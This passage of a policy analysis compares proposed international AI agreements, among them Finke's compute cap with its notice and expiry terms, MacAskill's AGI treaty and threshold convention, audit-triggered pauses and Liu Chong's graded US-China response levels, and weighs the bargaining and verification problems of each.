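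A state could lose that protection before the five years were up. If the parties accepted a set of conditions in year four, the cap would presumably stay until those conditions were met, even if that took 20 years. A government would have exchanged a fixed expiry date for a test that its AI industry might never pass, judged by an organisation it does not control. Non-nuclear states gave up a similar chance to bargain when they made the NPT permanent in 1995. Drafters could reduce the danger by keeping a final expiry date alongside the conditions, so that if the conditions were still unmet by then, the cap would end unless the parties renewed it.

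Under Finke's assumptions, NATO's 32 members and China would all have to accept the conditions. If each of these 33 governments had a 95% chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept would be only about 18%. Real governments follow their allies and trade favours, so the true chance could be much higher. Finke also suggests that the consent of a smaller group might be enough. This would make agreement easier, but states outside the group would be bound by conditions they had not accepted, much as they would be under the MIRI draft.

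Finke also does not specify how many parties must support the two-year extension. If all of them must, any one government can end the cap for everyone by refusing. If a majority is enough, a government that discovers it made a concession it did not foresee could be bound by it for two more years.

### Where the four months come from

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough for the signatories to leave in time to stay ahead. According to Epoch AI data that Finke cites, the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre was 12 months, but one frontier facility had taken only about four. He therefore recommends four months' notice. That is short by past standards, at the 28th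 percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study.

The calculation assumes that signatories notice the construction at once. If the outside state began on 1 January, it could finish on 1 May. A signatory that found out on 1 March and gave notice that day would be free on 1 July, two months after the outside state could start training. Finke acknowledges that the right period would change if construction became faster, or if the signatories could reliably detect or prevent a build-up.

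The right notice period also depends on how high the cap is. Finke has in mind a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. An outsider would need far less compute to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak would reach it in 29 days, and an ordinary data centre could already have room for them. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period for such a low cap might have to be a few weeks. But that would give the remaining parties almost no warning that one of the leading states was about to resume training.

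The emergency Finke chose is a change in the outside world. A government whose own forecast proved wrong might have more trouble showing that an extraordinary event had occurred. The usual wording lets the departing state decide whether one has, so it could probably leave anyway, with some damage to its reputation. Finke includes the clause largely because he expects there to be a capable outsider, and says he would not recommend one otherwise. Without the clause, a country that had misjudged its need for AI would have to wait for the agreement to expire.

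### Whether five years is too long

Finke gives no similar calculation for the five years. If a measure of AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 15 times in that period and rise by a factor of about 33,000. The factor would be about 380 if it doubled every seven months, and 32 if it doubled every year. The highest figure shows how much capability could grow in states outside the agreement, or how far off a forecast could be if the cap worked poorly. It is not a forecast of growth under the agreement, which is meant to slow progress.

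Finke accepts that a cap on compute would not stop progress. If efficiency tripled each year, the lowest of the published estimates discussed earlier, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve what would have required 243 times as much compute at the start. The effective limit on capability would therefore have loosened considerably before the new organisation's first condition took effect.

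His recommendation includes a way to raise the cap but no way to lower it. A country might give up larger training runs in return for safety and find by year three that the cap no longer provided much safety. Invoking a relaxation condition would not help, because loosening the cap would make the problem worse. An agreement that lasts this long would also need a procedure for tightening the cap, with the risk that states would sign without knowing how tight the limits would become.

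Five years may also be too short for some harms to show. In the example of the middle-sized country that accepted a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the full harm appeared only in year eight. If the parties never agreed on conditions, Finke's design would free that country by year seven at the latest. By then many of its engineers might have left. An earlier review would help only if officials measured the loss of skills from the start, because the country's hospitals and factories might still be doing well with foreign AI.

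### What happens as the expiry date approaches

Finke objects to a fixed time limit mainly because developers who expect no renewal will use the last months to prepare. Suppose the cap was 10^24 FLOP and a company could still buy chips to run its existing models. It might have 100,000 H100s by the expiry date. In the next 100 days, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 350 times the old cap. With the 243-fold improvement in methods, a run of that size would be equivalent to using roughly 85,000 times the cap with the methods available when the agreement began.

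Such a jump might be more dangerous than steady growth, and every competitor would have a reason to attempt it first. To prevent it, the parties might have to restrict chip purchases and training preparations near the end of the term, which would be another concession and harder to enforce. Writing scheduled increases in the cap into the text would be a safer way to end the agreement. If the cap rose tenfold each year, it would reach 3.5 × 10^26 after about two and a half years.

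The deadline would also attract lobbying, since interested groups would know when to press governments. It would also let each party demand better terms for staying. Suppose the cap is worth 100 a year to state A and 20 to state B. If a two-year extension fails, A loses 200 and B loses 40. B can threaten to refuse, and if they divide the total benefit of 240 equally, A must pay B 80. This is useful if B misjudged the original bargain and is correcting it, but A might have to pay the same amount even if B had misjudged nothing.

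Suppose B's laboratories closed during the first five years. A no longer fears competition from B, so the extension is worth only 10 a year to A. The total benefit has fallen to 60, and an equal division would require B to pay A 10. Both states still have the same legal right to refuse, but A now has more bargaining power. An expiry date therefore protects a weaker state best if the agreement lets it keep enough skill and hardware to make refusal credible.

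### Waiting until after AGI

MacAskill's interim treaty for a joint AGI project would also set a deadline for reopening its terms, but the date would depend on when AGI is developed. Under the draft published by Forethought, members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If they signed in 2027 and achieved AGI in 2030, they would have until 2035. Without AGI, the interim terms could last 18 years, from 2027 to 2045.

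This would catch a division of votes and profits that looked fair in 2027 but absurd once the members knew what AGI was worth. But it would miss many concessions that mattered earlier, such as a lower threshold for outside training that shut a Korean company out of frontier AI well before the deadline.

The five years after AGI might be the most important of all. If AI improved as quickly during them as Forethought fears it might, the project could dominate the world economy before its members had to renegotiate. MacAskill also sets a high threshold for AGI, so a system that could do 90% of economically useful tasks might transform the economy without starting the five-year period.

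If members disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, a committee of experts would decide. The draft has no rule for choosing the experts, and their selection is not on its list of major decisions. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore appoint the committee with its 52% of the votes. It could also block the definitive terms if they counted as an amendment to the treaty. The draft has no provision for a missed deadline, so the United States might benefit from letting the old terms continue. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but this is the last of his five aims, which he lists roughly in order of importance.

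### A convention when AI reaches a threshold

*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes postponing most of the negotiation until an intelligence explosion begins. Governments would first agree on a threshold that marked its start, and would use technical benchmarks and an expert panel to confirm that AI had reached it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. Countries that verifiably paused their own development could send delegates.

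The delegates would draft treaties on restricting AI, investing in safety and protecting democracy. They would also discuss who should own the resources on Earth and in space that AI made accessible, how people would keep economic power when machines did most of the work, and whether digital beings should have rights. MacAskill wants the threshold to be low enough to be reached before a catastrophe, but high enough that delegates could use advanced AI to help them deliberate. He wants the convention to meet before one country gains an irreversible advantage.

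Waiting for the convention best preserves a state's chance to learn more before it commits, because the state would not have accepted a quota years earlier on the basis of a bad forecast. But the delegates would have only a month, while development is paused, to settle questions far broader than the size of a chip quota. Intelsat's members took four years from the start of talks to agree on permanent terms for a satellite network. A rushed constitution for the age of superintelligence could contain larger unforeseen concessions than any of the current drafts. The convention would be safer if it adopted only short interim terms and left permanent shares of land, space or votes for later.

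The United States would lose relatively little by pausing for the month. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so pausing alone would use up about a seventh of that lead. Washington could still prevent the convention by refusing to pause, or delay it by disputing the benchmark results. A developer could also keep its strongest system secret, so governments would need access to unreleased models for the trigger to work.

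China could refuse to attend. In September 2026, according to CNA, the state newspaper China Daily compared a proposal from American AI leaders for coordinated restraint to a club that wrote its rules before inviting its guests. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally regards American proposals to limit a capability as "being a trap". At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. A convention called by Washington when its lead is greatest would face the same suspicion.

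### Pausing only when auditors find a danger

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's 2025 paper *International agreements on AI safety* proposes a conditional treaty that would at first let developers train models above a compute threshold if they accepted strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

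If large models turned out to be safe, this arrangement would let developers keep building them without waiting for governments to amend a treaty. That would avoid one of the most serious harms a compute cap could cause. A country would also find it easier to leave the agreement, because it would still have an AI industry and employed researchers.

A government that joined would concede authority. It might think it was accepting safety inspections and later find that foreign institutes could stop its leading company from completing a model. It would be hard to predict how often this would happen, because "unacceptable" depends on how much danger the institutes will tolerate. The compute threshold could also miss dangerous systems trained below it.

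The institutes' voting rule would determine who could block a pause. If a pause required a unanimous vote, the developer's home government could protect its company through its own institute. Under majority rule, institutes from countries with competing companies could outvote the home government's institute. A pause that ended after a few weeks unless the institutes renewed it would limit the harm from a mistaken decision, but an institute that feared a catastrophe might consider a few weeks too short.

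### Graded responses instead of one line

Liu Chong, who heads a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, has suggested a looser arrangement. His institute is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, so his ideas may have some official support, though they are not government policy. The South China Morning Post reported them on 30 September 2026, and 최 summarised them in South Korea's Newspim (*AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*).

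Liu argues that AI changes too quickly for governments to draw one clear line between safe and dangerous. He wants the United States and China to adjust their response as the risk changes. They would first need to agree on some basic questions, including when an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to adopt the other's industrial policy or share its core technology and model weights. Liu intends the arrangement to survive even if their competition gets worse.

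Liu does not list the levels in these accounts. As an illustration, the governments might exchange a warning at the lowest level, share test results at the next, slow certain training runs at a third and stop them at the highest. They could return to a lower level when the danger passed. Such a system would let governments loosen a limit that had become needlessly strict, and states would not have to give up a whole class of AI at the start.

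The definitions would be the main source of unforeseen concessions. Suppose both governments promised to stop training any system that showed "dangerous autonomy". If the term were later interpreted to cover ordinary AI agents that book travel and write software, the governments would have promised far more than they intended. Liu also wants American companies to lead on disclosure because many of their best models are closed, so the United States might reveal more than it learned. His proposal would not restore a company or research community that had shut down during a long halt in training.

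Either government could block a stronger response by denying that the risk had reached the next level. An outside panel could make that harder, but both governments would have to trust it. Some starting points for a common scale already exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would bring in both countries' leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her colleague Kyle Chan expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

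Graded levels are closest to what Washington and Beijing are discussing, because the two governments could begin with warnings and add restraints later. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found little detail in China's record of the meeting. If the guardrails begin as an exchange of warnings, each government could learn how the other interprets incidents before promising to stop training in response to one.
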